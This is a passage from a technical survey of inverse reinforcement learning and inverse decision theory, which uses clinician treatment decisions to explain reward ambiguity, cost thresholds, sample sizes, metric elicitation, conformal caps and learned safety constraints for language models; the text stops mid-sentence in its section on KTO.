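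Skalse and Abate show that even when a learner knows the discount function of someone who discounts inconsistently over time, that person's behaviour determines their reward function only up to a modified form of potential shaping. In general, this leaves too many possible reward functions to work out what the person would do with a different discount function. The learner therefore can't reliably infer the plan the person would follow if they discounted consistently.

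### A rational, a perverse and an indifferent clinician

All these models assume that the clinician is at least roughly rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a learner could infer her rationality along with her reward. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy and includes all the person's skills and biases. The learner knows the clinician's policy exactly and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

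Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the person's planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The table shows three accounts of a clinician treating a patient with pneumonia.

| Account | Reward for treating | Reward for not treating | How she chooses | What a learner maximising this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, reward R | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Treats |
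| Perverse, reward −R | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | Does not treat |
| No reward | 0 | 0 | Always treats | Either |

If we extend each account to every state in the same way, all three predict the same decisions everywhere, so more records cannot distinguish between them. The rational account is also less informative than it looks because it rewards whatever she does, like the utility function that fits every record of behaviour, so every mistake counts as intentional.

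Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

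Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its negative. The correct account of the clinician consists of her reward function and a planner with all her biases. A second account can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. This account produces the same policy and is hardly longer, but a learner that adopted its reward would work against everything she wants.

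Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct account is a single character. The argument therefore applies only to languages that, like ordinary ones, need just a few symbols for operations such as reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the correct account is considerably more complex than those in the table. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price people will pay, and why the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, a learner that favours simplicity will choose a wrong account over the correct one.

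Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake that do not follow from observed behaviour alone. They argue that people must already share some of these, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Noisy optimality is a strong assumption of this kind, and they hope researchers can find weaker ones that still let a learner infer the rest from data.

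Few people would object to ruling out the perverse clinician by assuming that clinicians usually try to achieve their own aims. Cases between the extremes are harder. Suppose a clinician prescribes antibiotics for nearly every cough. She may dread missing pneumonia, or she may overestimate how common it is. The learner should follow her priorities in the first case and correct her mistake in the second, but her prescriptions may be the same in both cases.

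### Inferring attitudes to risk

A learner can avoid part of this difficulty if the reward is already known, for example because it is money. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this case, where the learner infers the person's attitude to risk. It models the person as choosing the policy with the highest expected value of U(total reward), where U is an increasing function. A concave U again describes caution, and a convex U describes risk-seeking.

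In this model, a decision can depend on how much the person has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between €50 for certain and a risky option that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to take the risky option if they have already earned €1,000. Standard IRL models rule this out unless the state includes the amount earned.

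To test this, they asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point of a five-step problem with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount earned so far. This is evidence against the standard assumption, at least for this small group, but other models with memory could also explain the result.

One of their algorithms starts with a guess for U and finds the optimal policy under it. It then compares the totals this policy earns with those the person earned. If the policy reaches a given total more often than the person did, the algorithm lowers U at that total, and if it does so less often, the algorithm raises U there. It repeats these steps until the person's behaviour is close to optimal under U, while ensuring that U never decreases as the total rises.

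Many functions can pass this test in a single environment. Suppose that a person takes €50 for certain over an even chance of €150 or nothing, and set U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 1. Her choice shows that U(50) is at least 0.5, but U(100) can still lie anywhere between U(50) and 1. If she is later offered €100 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of €150, a learner that inferred U(100) = 0.7 predicts that she will gamble, while one that inferred 0.9 predicts that she will take the €100. If every action has a certain result, her behaviour reveals nothing about U, because the largest total then maximises every increasing U.

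Lazzati and Metelli show that this ambiguity can lead to wrong predictions when either the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one compatible U may be much worse under another. They also prove that, with at least three states, two actions and two steps, knowing all the optimal policies for every possible environment would determine U exactly. This resembles the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction. The method still requires a known reward, and they leave the harder problem of learning the reward and U together for future work.

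### Narrowing the possibilities

Observing the same person in several environments can also narrow down the reward itself. In the drug example, let a be the reward for recovery and b the reward for relapse. If the clinician's choices show that the old drug is worth 3 to her and the new one 3.6, then

0.75a + 0.25b = 3 and 0.9a + 0.1b = 3.6.

The only solution is a = 4 and b = 0, which rules out the reward for relapse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result by Amin and Singh (2016). If a learner could see optimal behaviour under all possible transition probabilities, only the harmless choice of zero and unit would remain ambiguous. Skalse and Abate cite similar work by Cao and colleagues (2021) on entropy-maximising behaviour.

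Nobody can watch a clinician in every possible hospital, but a learner could ask her about situations she has not met, such as whether she would rather see a patient recover or relapse. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards agree on every comparison between gambles over histories that begin in the same state, they differ only by shaping and a positive multiple. In principle, then, her answers to all such comparisons would rule out redistribution, and the remaining ambiguity would be harmless under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stayed the same.

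Neither approach answers Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because a perverse clinician could be perverse in every hospital and in every answer. Observing her in several environments or asking her several questions identifies her reward only if the learner knows how her choices depend on it.

Research on human biases can supply some of this knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and planning only a few steps ahead. This works best when researchers already know what form the bias takes. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward from data in separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties. When a learner infers both from the same behaviour and favours simple explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate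 accounts are again among the best fits.

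## Recovering relative costs from yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the clinician decides once per patient whether to treat, and no decision affects a later one. A learner then needs no transition probabilities or discount factor. It only has to infer how many times worse she considers a missed case than a false alarm.

### From a cost table to a threshold

The table below gives a cost for each decision in each true state, including the side effects of treatment.

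| | Patient is healthy | Patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 3 | 2 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 14 |

If the patient is ill with probability p, treating costs 3(1 − p) + 2p on average and not treating costs 14p. Treating is at least as good when

3(1 − p) ≤ 12p, that is, when p ≥ 3/15 = 20 per cent.

Only the differences within each column affect this result. Treating a healthy patient costs 3 more than leaving them alone, and failing to treat an ill one costs 12 more than treating them. If F is the first difference (the cost of a false alarm) and M is the second (the cost of a miss), the clinician should treat when

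p ≥ F / (F + M).

If the costs of a false alarm (F) and a miss (M) are scaled to add up to 1, the threshold equals F. If a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, and a doctor should treat even a patient who is 98 per cent likely to be healthy.

Elkan notes that choosing a unit and a baseline removes two of the table's four numbers, and that decisions depend on only one of the remaining two. The other reflects how bad illness is regardless of what the clinician does. For example, adding 10 to both entries in the "ill" column makes illness worse but gives her no new reason to treat. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the single number also ranks imperfect decision rules correctly, because any rule's expected cost under the full table is a positive multiple of its expected cost under the one-number version, plus a constant.

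Decisions therefore reveal very little about a cost table. In the German credit table that Elkan criticises, refusing a good customer costs 1 and lending to a bad one costs 5. A correct table would assign 0 to both kinds of refusal, −1 to a loan that the customer repays and 5 to a default. Under either table, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1/6, so someone who saw only its lending decisions could not discover the error. The error affects only the totals. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer for each combination of decision and outcome, and so loses 4, with a bank that has four customers who all repay, and so gains 4. The difference should be 8, but it is 6 under the published table.

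A developer who already knows the costs can apply the threshold to a program's probability estimates, as Elkan recommends, or build the costs into training.

### Working backwards from decisions

Inverse decision theory infers the threshold from the decisions. Suppose a clinician saw five patients whose probabilities of pneumonia were 5, 12, 18, 22 and 40 per cent, and treated only the last two. Her threshold must be above 18 per cent and no higher than 22 per cent. A threshold c corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − c)/c, so she considers a miss between 3.5 and 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm, or about 4 times at the midpoint. The patients at 5, 12 and 40 per cent do not narrow this range. If she had treated the patient at 12 per cent but not the one at 18, no threshold would fit, and she could not have been minimising expected cost under any cost table with these probabilities.

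Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many records a learner needs. Its estimate is sure to be within ε of the true threshold if the record includes one patient whose probability is at most ε above the threshold and another whose probability is at most ε below it. Let d be the density of patients near the threshold, so that each of these two bands contains a share dε of all patients. The chance that n patients all fall outside a given band is (1 − dε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−dεn). The chance that at least one band stays empty is then at most 2e^(−dεn), and this is no more than δ once

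n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (dε).

If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 185 records are enough to estimate the threshold to within 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the learner needs 1,845 records. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

Extreme cost ratios take many more records to estimate. If the threshold is known to within 2 percentage points, an estimate of 20 per cent puts the ratio between 3.5 and 4.6, but an estimate of 1 per cent puts it anywhere above about 32. To narrow the ratio to between 90 and 110, the learner must find the threshold to within a tenth of a percentage point, which takes about 3,700 records even when d is 1.

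When every case is clear-cut, d is 0, so no number of such records is enough to recover the relative costs. A more accurate test will therefore improve a hospital's decisions but make its records less informative about its clinicians' priorities.

The calculation also assumes that the costs are the same in every case. Elkan describes a credit card company that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it earns 2 per cent of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. This company should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 per cent. A learner that ignored the amounts would find no single threshold that fits the company's decisions.

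If the learner knows what the costs depend on, it can estimate a threshold for each group of cases. Laidlaw and Russell propose this as a test of fairness. If an emergency doctor treats insured patients when the probability of disease is above 20 per cent, but uninsured patients only when it is above 30 per cent, she apparently considers a missed diagnosis less serious when the patient has no insurance.

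### Clinicians who use simpler rules

Some clinicians do not use all the information they have. Laidlaw and Russell model such a clinician as choosing the best rule from a restricted set, such as the rules that ignore a blood test. The table shows the decisions of a clinician who looks only at whether the patient has a fever.

| Patient | Chance of illness given fever and blood test | Chance of illness given fever alone | Decision |
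|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, positive test | 60% | 30% | Treat |
| Fever, negative test | 10% | 30% | Treat |
| No fever, positive test | 40% | 12% | Do not treat |
| No fever, negative test | 5% | 12% | Do not treat |

No threshold on the full probabilities fits her decisions, because she treats at 10 per cent but not at 40. A learner that models her as ignoring the blood test can use the probabilities given fever alone to infer that her threshold lies between 12 and 30 per cent. It can then improve on her decisions by applying a threshold of 20 per cent to the full probabilities, which would mean treating only the two groups with a positive test.

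The same sample-size formula applies, with d now measured on the probabilities that the clinician effectively uses. As the relative cost of false alarms rises, the best rule in the set of rules may stop treating some patients but must never start treating others. Rules that ignore certain information satisfy this condition.

If the learner does not know which information she ignores, it has to work out her set of rules as well as her costs. The number of records in Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the guarantee requires a further technical condition, without which the costs sometimes cannot be identified. If she relies on only a few pieces of information, the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of pieces available.

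Laidlaw and Russell show that even unlimited data cannot identify a clinician's costs if we assume only that her decisions are close to the best possible. This is because her expected cost hardly changes near the best threshold. If probabilities are evenly spread and her costs imply a threshold of 20 per cent, using 22 per cent instead raises her expected cost by only a quarter of 1 per cent. Her decisions are therefore nearly optimal under many different cost ratios. For the same reason, a learner that only has to decide well can tolerate small errors in the threshold and may not need to estimate the costs at all.

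### When the clinician's probabilities are wrong

All these results assume that the learner knows each patient's probability of illness and that the clinician acts on the same probability, or on one the learner can compute. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that learners rarely know the true probabilities in practice, though they can estimate them from data. Finding out what the clinician believed is harder.

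Suppose she trained in a hospital where a third of patients with certain symptoms had pneumonia, and now works in one where a fifth do. The odds of pneumonia for a typical patient were 1/2 there and are 1/4 here. Elkan derives a formula for how a correct probability changes when only the base rate changes. It implies that estimates based on the old hospital overstate every patient's odds by a factor of 2. She therefore estimates a probability of 33 per cent (odds of 1/2) for a patient whose true probability is 20 per cent (odds of 1/4). The table compares her with two colleagues.

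| | How much worse she considers a miss | How much she overstates the odds | Lowest true probability at which she treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate colleague | 4 times | Not at all | 20% |
| Clinician | 2 times | 2 times | 20% |
| Very pessimistic colleague | Equally bad | 4 times | 20% |

All three make the same decision for every patient, so more records would not help distinguish them. A learner that uses the true probabilities infers a cost ratio of 4 for each of them, because only the product of the cost ratio and the error in the odds can be inferred from the decisions. A system using that ratio would treat patients with probabilities between 20 and 33 per cent, whom the clinician would leave untreated if she knew the true risks. The apparent unfairness to uninsured patients could likewise come from a mistaken belief that they are less often ill.

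Psychologists have long faced this problem. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) notes that the criterion estimated in signal detection theory, which models how people detect faint stimuli, combines prior beliefs with a cost function.

People also don't always switch sharply from one decision to the other. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models telling similar cases apart as costly effort. In this model, the chance of choosing an action rises gradually with the evidence, and it rises fastest in the region where the better action changes. The steepness of the rise depends on both the cost of the effort and the stakes.

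One remedy is to ask for the probabilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask language models that diagnose patients for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision. They then find the costs that make the decisions most likely, allowing for the kind of random error that produces the Bradley–Terry model. The models may also defer the decision, and the method estimates the cost of deferring too. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected cost is 1 − p for treating and 4p for not treating. Treating is therefore best when p is at least 50 per cent, not treating is best when p is at most 12.5 per cent, and deferring is best in between. These two thresholds determine the cost of deferring relative to a false alarm and relative to a miss.

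Stated probabilities solve the problem only if the model bases its decisions on them. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small language models the costs of each kind of error and asked for a probability and a decision in the same reply. When the models answered without first reasoning step by step, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Adding the costs to the prompt also changed the stated probabilities, even though the evidence was the same.

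### Asking people to compare classifiers

Another way around the problem is to show people the results of different decision rules. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, show a doctor how many false alarms and missed cases each of two classifiers (programs that label each patient as ill or healthy) produces, and ask which classifier she prefers. Because she sees these results, her own estimates of risk do not affect her answer.

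Suppose 3,200 patients have probabilities of illness spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each threshold gives a different classifier.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed cases | Total cost if a miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 12.5% | 1,225 | 25 | 1,325 |
| 25% | 900 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 37.5% | 625 | 225 | 1,525 |
| 50% | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 75% | 100 | 900 | 3,700 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

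As the threshold rises, the total cost falls to a single minimum and then rises. If the doctor prefers the classifier at 25 per cent to those at 0 and 50 per cent, her best threshold must lie between 0 and 50. If she then prefers it to those at 12.5 and 37.5 per cent, the best threshold lies between those two. Each round halves the range, so five rounds narrow it to about 3 percentage points. At three questions a round, that takes 15 answers, compared with the 185 observed decisions that the earlier calculation required for similar precision. The published algorithm searches over the relative weights of the two kinds of correct decision, which is equivalent. The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

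In practice, difficult comparisons limit precision. The classifiers at 12.5 and 25 per cent have total costs of 1,325 and 1,300, which differ by only 2 per cent, yet they are the best choices for quite different cost ratios, 7 and 3. A doctor who cannot tell such similar totals apart may send the search in the wrong direction. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that she may answer wrongly whenever two classifiers are nearly equally good, and show that the error in the weights then grows at most with the square root of the smallest difference she can reliably judge. To halve this bound on the error, she would have to judge differences a quarter as large.

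The doctor might want a high F1 score rather than a low sum of costs. F1 is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of treated patients who are ill and the share of ill patients who are treated. The best rule for F1 is still a threshold on the probability of illness, equal to half the highest F1 score that any rule can reach. If that highest score is 0.8 in one hospital, she treats patients whose probability of illness is above 40 per cent, and appears to consider a miss 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 0.4 in a second hospital, she treats above 20 per cent, and appears to consider a miss 4 times as bad. A cost ratio inferred from her decisions in the first hospital would therefore mispredict her decisions in the second. Hiranandani and colleagues extend their method to such metrics by searching for both the best and the worst classifier and finding a metric that fits both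 answers.

Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, tried the method on ten people, who compared charts of how two computer systems had classified patients for cancer. All ten gave more weight to missed cases, by factors from about 1.8 to 31, with six of the factors between 6 and 7. Each person then made 15 further comparisons between randomly chosen systems. The fitted weights predicted between 73 and 100 per cent of each person's answers, and at least 87 per cent for nine of the ten. Yet none could say with full confidence how much worse a missed case was, so a person's choices may fit a cost ratio that the person can't state.

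These results are preliminary. The participants were aged 25 to 28, all had studied at graduate level, and none reported working in healthcare. Hiranandani also points out that the study had no baseline. Since everyone gave more weight to missed cases, predicting that people would choose the system with fewer misses might also have done well. Laidlaw and Russell caution more generally that people may judge a described trade-off differently from one they face in practice. A doctor who accepts 325 more false alarms to avoid 75 misses when looking at a chart may not make the same choice on the ward.

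### Choosing when to stop testing

So far the clinician has decided using the evidence she already has. Often she can order another test first, and how long she keeps testing also provides information about her costs. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, infers costs from such behaviour. In the simplest case, each test has the same cost. She stops and treats once illness seems likely enough, stops without treating once it seems unlikely enough, and otherwise orders another test.

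The learner's data include each patient's true state, the final decision and the average number of tests, but not the test results or the clinician's beliefs. The data must come from at least two environments that differ only in the costs of errors, so the cost of a test is the same in each. Krishnamurthy presents a theorem that the behaviour fits a clinician who minimises expected cost if and only if some set of costs satisfies two conditions. First, within each environment, she could not have lowered her expected cost by switching to the other final decision. Second, she could not have lowered her total cost across environments by using one environment's testing strategy in the other.

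Suppose half the patients in each of two wards are ill, and that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In the first ward the clinician orders 3 tests on average and is wrong about 10 per cent of patients. In the second she orders 6 and is wrong about 2 per cent. Let an error cost as much as L₁ tests in the first ward and L₂ tests in the second. If she chose well in both wards,

0.10·L₁ + 3 ≤ 0.02·L₁ + 6, and 0.02·L₂ + 6 ≤ 0.10·L₂ + 3.

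So L₁ is at most 37.5 and L₂ is at least 37.5. The method returns this whole range because every pair of costs within it fits the records equally well. The range is wider if the two kinds of error may differ in cost. Suppose she misses 10 per cent of the ill patients in the first ward and treats 10 per cent of the healthy ones. Her final decisions are then optimal for any cost ratio between 1/9 and 9. Comparing the first ward with the second adds only that a miss and a false alarm together cost at most 75 tests, so we cannot tell from the records which error she considers worse.

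When the cost of gathering evidence is also unknown, the conditions have a trivial solution in which every outcome is equally good and gathering evidence has zero cost. Krishnamurthy excludes this solution by requiring the inequalities to hold by a margin, much as Ng and Russell excluded the reward function that is zero everywhere.

With this approach, the learner no longer needs the probability of illness that the clinician had in mind for each patient. The approach still assumes that the clinician knows how common the illness is and how reliable the tests are. If she orders more tests in the second ward only because she wrongly believes that its tests are less accurate, the learner will infer that she considers errors there more costly.

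## Learning a decision boundary when costs are never stated

A learner can sometimes copy the clinician's decisions without working out her cost ratio. Suppose she treats every patient who scores at least 37 on a blood test, and the learner considers only rules that treat everyone at or above some score. If scores are whole numbers, one treated patient at 37 and one untreated patient at 36 are enough to identify her rule. Inverse decision theory would also use each patient's probability of illness to infer a cost ratio from this boundary, but a learner that only has to reproduce the boundary doesn't need the ratio.

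More generally, suppose the learner considers N rules, one of which is the clinician's, and picks any rule that agrees with all n decisions in her record. A rule that disagrees with hers on more than a share ε of patients passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that any such rule passes is therefore at most N·e^(−εn), and this is no more than δ once

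n ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε.

With 1,000 rules, 991 records are enough to be 95 per cent confident that the learner will agree with the clinician on 99 per cent of patients. The remaining 1 per cent could include serious mistakes, but more records make disagreements of every kind rarer, so the expected loss falls towards zero whatever the costs are.

### When no available rule matches the expert

Developers often restrict a learner to simple rules, and sometimes none of these rules matches the expert's decisions. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, show that this is when costs matter. They assume each decision in each case has a utility between 0 and 1, but they don't assume these utilities follow any pattern. The learner must find which of its allowed rules has the highest average utility.

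The paper's opening example has three equally common clusters of cases, and two linear rules each get one cluster wrong. Suppose the clusters are infants, younger adults and patients over 60, and the learner can use only a single age cut-off. The clinician treats infants and patients over 60 but not younger adults. The stake in a case is the utility gained by deciding correctly instead of incorrectly. The stakes in the table are invented.

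| | Infants | Younger adults | Over 60 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's decision | Treat | Do not treat | Treat | |
| Stake | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| Gain if only over-60s are treated | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Gain if only infants are treated | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 |

(Treating everyone also gets one cluster wrong, and gains 0.37 on average.)

Treating only the over-60s is best, but the learner cannot infer this from the clinician's decisions, which would be the same if the stakes for infants and over-60s were swapped. Treating only infants would then be best. Whichever cluster the learner's rule gets wrong, the decisions are compatible with a stake of 0.9 in that cluster and 0.2 in another. In that case the learner loses (0.9 − 0.2)/3 = 0.23 per patient compared with the best rule, and more labels do not reduce the loss.

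Asking the clinician to compare decisions for a single patient does not help either. If there are only two possible decisions, her answer just repeats the label. If there are more, her comparisons rank the possible mistakes, but only within that case. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a person teaching a program to recognise roadside objects. The person can say that mistaking a stop sign for a postbox is worse than mistaking it for a red light, but the program still has no way to determine whether to get the stop sign or the postbox right if it cannot do both.

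### Comparing several cases at once

Bhatia and colleagues therefore let the learner ask about up to k cases together. With k = 2, the learner can ask whether it is better to decide correctly for the patient over 60 and wrongly for the infant, or the other way round. The clinician's answer is enough to choose between the two rules in the table.

Larger values of k let the learner measure the stakes. It first finds the case with the largest stake by comparing cases in pairs, then measures every other stake against it. Suppose k is 16 and the learner is measuring the stake for an infant. It asks three questions:

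1. Is it better to decide correctly for eight infants or for four patients over 60? The stakes add up to 1.6 and 3.6, so the clinician chooses the over-60s, and an infant's stake must be below half of the largest.
2. Eight infants or two patients over 60? The totals are 1.6 and 1.8, so the infant's stake is below a quarter of the largest.
3. Eight infants or one patient over 60? The totals are 1.6 and 0.9, so it is above an eighth.

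Each answer halves the range. After log₂k − 1 questions, the learner knows the stake to within 2/k times the largest stake, which is one eighth of it when k = 16. The learner then picks the rule that does best on the sampled cases, weighted by their estimated stakes. For n cases, it asks on the order of n log k questions. With 1,000 patients and the same k, it needs about 1,000 questions to find the correct decisions, 1,000 to find the largest stake and 3,000 to measure the others.

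Bhatia and colleagues prove that, apart from the sampling error that would remain even with known utilities, the loss is at most

(2/k) × largest stake × share of sampled cases that the best rule gets wrong.

In the example this is (2/16) × 0.9 × (1/3), or about 0.04 per patient. Doubling k halves it and takes only one more question per patient. If some rule in the class matches all of the expert's decisions, the last factor is zero, so the learner loses nothing by not knowing the utilities. The learner also never has to predict the stakes for patients outside its sample. It needs one number for each sampled case, but not a general theory of what the clinician values.

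No method can make the loss shrink faster than 1/k in every problem. Suppose k is 10, and a rule can be right about patients of type A or type B but not both. Out of every 61 patients, 30 are of type A, with a stake of 1 each, and 31 are of type B, with a stake of either 0.98 or 0.94 each. Type B has the larger total stake if the figure is 0.98 (30.4 against 30), and type A does if it is 0.94 (30 against 29.1). The learner cannot tell these cases apart by asking the clinician questions about ten patients, because in both cases she favours type A when the numbers on each side are equal and type B when there are more patients of type B. The learner may therefore pick the wrong rule, though it loses only about 0.01 per patient.

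Questions about more cases are also harder to answer. If the clinician gives the wrong answer with probability η, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer, which multiplies the number of questions by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 1.6 when she errs 10 per cent of the time and 25 when she errs 40 per cent. But repetition works only if her errors are independent, and someone who misjudges eight infants against two older patients may well do so every time. Bhatia and colleagues leave open how quickly answers get worse as k grows. At the extreme, the expert compares whole rules over all cases, as in the classifier comparisons of the previous section. This would identify the best rule exactly, but for a task with a million images the expert would have to judge a million predictions at once.

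### Capping one kind of error

One way for developers to set a boundary without asking anyone about costs is to cap the rate of one error and make the other as rare as possible. A hospital might require that its program miss at most 6.25 per cent of ill patients, then look for the rule with the fewest false alarms.

The cap implies a price. To see this, charge λ for each missed case and 1 for each false alarm, and choose λ so that the cheapest rule just meets the cap. This λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. By the threshold formula, the cheapest rule treats a patient whose probability of illness is p when

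p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

In the earlier example of 3,200 patients, probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half the patients are ill. A threshold of t misses 1,600t² ill patients and causes 1,600(1 − t)² false alarms. The cap allows 100 missed cases, so t is 25 per cent, λ is 3 and there are 900 false alarms. No rule that meets the cap can have fewer, because its total cost would then be below the minimum, which this threshold achieves. The multiplier λ is also the number of false alarms avoided per extra missed case if the hospital relaxes the cap slightly. Of every four patients just above the threshold, one is ill, so leaving them untreated adds one missed case and avoids three false alarms. If the hospital tightens the cap to 1 per cent of ill patients, the threshold falls to 10 per cent and λ rises to 9.

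A program can meet such a cap even if its probabilities are wrong. *Conformal prediction* sets the cut-off from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a hospital ranks 99 past ill patients by the program's estimated probability of illness, from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th estimate as its cut-off. If new patients resemble the old ones, the next ill patient is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so has at least a 90 per cent chance of reaching the cut-off.

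The hospital needs a separate cap on the error rate among ill patients. If illness is rare, a program can keep its overall error rate below 10 per cent and still miss almost everyone who is ill. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared the two kinds of cap in 3,150 runs on 15 datasets with one rarer class, such as fraudulent payments. With only an overall cap, the share of rare cases whose true class was among the program's answers fell below 1 per cent on the most unbalanced data. Separate caps raised this share by 61.7 percentage points on average. But an answer that includes both classes counts as correct, so the program still has to handle the cases it has not decided.

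Singh and colleagues send those cases to a human reviewer, which adds the cost of a review. If the hospital caps both error rates at 10 per cent for the 3,200 patients, the program treats patients above 68 per cent, leaves those below 32 per cent untreated and refers the 37 per cent of patients in between. These are the best decisions if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad and a referral costs 0.32 times as much as either. Singh and colleagues have to specify costs explicitly to find out whether referral is worthwhile. It is if a review costs less than the saving from fewer errors per referred patient. For example, if referring 200 of every 1,000 patients lowers the cost of errors by 60, each review must cost less than 0.3.

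### Learning a safe region

A learner can also use examples to learn which behaviour is acceptable, without asking how bad unacceptable behaviour is. Sometimes examples of safe behaviour are enough. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes a result by Lindner and colleagues for constraints on expected totals, such as a limit on the average dose. If several demonstrated policies are safe, so is any policy whose expected totals are a weighted average of theirs. Suppose one safe treatment policy averages 2 days in hospital and 6 doses, and another averages 8 days and 2 doses. A policy that averages 5 days and 4 doses must then satisfy every constraint of this kind that the other two satisfy. The learner doesn't need to know the constraints or the demonstrators' rewards, but it has to treat every other policy as possibly unsafe, including many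 that are safe.

Chen and colleagues adapt this idea to language models and add unsafe examples. A language model internally represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, which can be viewed as a point in a space with many dimensions. Their method, Safety Polytope, places several flat boundaries in a space derived from these points and classifies a text as safe only if it is on the safe side of all of them. It is trained on texts labelled safe or unsafe. A safe text incurs a penalty for each boundary it crosses or comes too close to, and an unsafe text incurs one unless it is clearly beyond the boundary assigned to it. When the model is about to produce unsafe text, the method moves the internal representation back into the safe region.

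On held-out examples, Safety Polytope classified 91.2 per cent correctly for Llama2-7B, 90.8 per cent for Ministral-8B and 84.0 per cent for Qwen2-1.5B. A neural network of similar size, which can learn curved boundaries, reached 97.3, 92.9 and 87.6 per cent. This suggests that some errors arise because no region with flat sides matches the labels, although a deeper network did no better than Safety Polytope on two of the three models. If the region's shape does cause errors, the method has the same problem as with the three clusters, because it must misclassify some texts and the labels do not show which mistakes are worst.

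By default, the training objective fixes the relative cost of false alarms and misses. Its penalties for safe and unsafe texts grow at the same rate, so at any one boundary a false alarm counts as much as a miss of the same size. Duplicating every unsafe text in the dataset would have the same effect as doubling the penalty for misses, so the developer sets the cost ratio by choosing how many examples of each kind to include.

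A more flexible region can reduce the number of errors that need weighing. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) learn a separate region for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as violence or drug abuse. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes each internal state with a few active features. With this step, two flat boundaries worked best for 12 of the 14 kinds on Qwen3.5-9B. On the instruction-tuned version, accuracy ranged from 95 to 99 per cent across the 13 kinds reported. They tested only on examples from the same dataset, not on prompts designed to get past the classifier. Accuracy also counts harmless refusals and dangerous answers equally, so 99 per cent accuracy could leave errors of either type.

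### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Developers can also train a language model directly on ratings of single responses, which users produce in far greater numbers than comparisons. The best-known method is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024). It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In experiments with monetary gambles, the median participant gave losses 2.25 times as much weight as gains.

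KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model from before training. Let r be the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is to give a response than the frozen copy, and let z be the average of r over the trained model's own responses. Define

s = 1/(1 + e^(−β(r − z))),

where β is a positive constant, so that s rises from 0 to 1 as the model comes to favour the response. A response with a thumbs-up adds λ_D(1 − s) to the training loss, and a response with a thumbs-down adds λ_U·s. The developer sets the two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones.

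These weights act as a cost ratio. Suppose a share p of the ratings of some response are thumbs-up. Its average loss is

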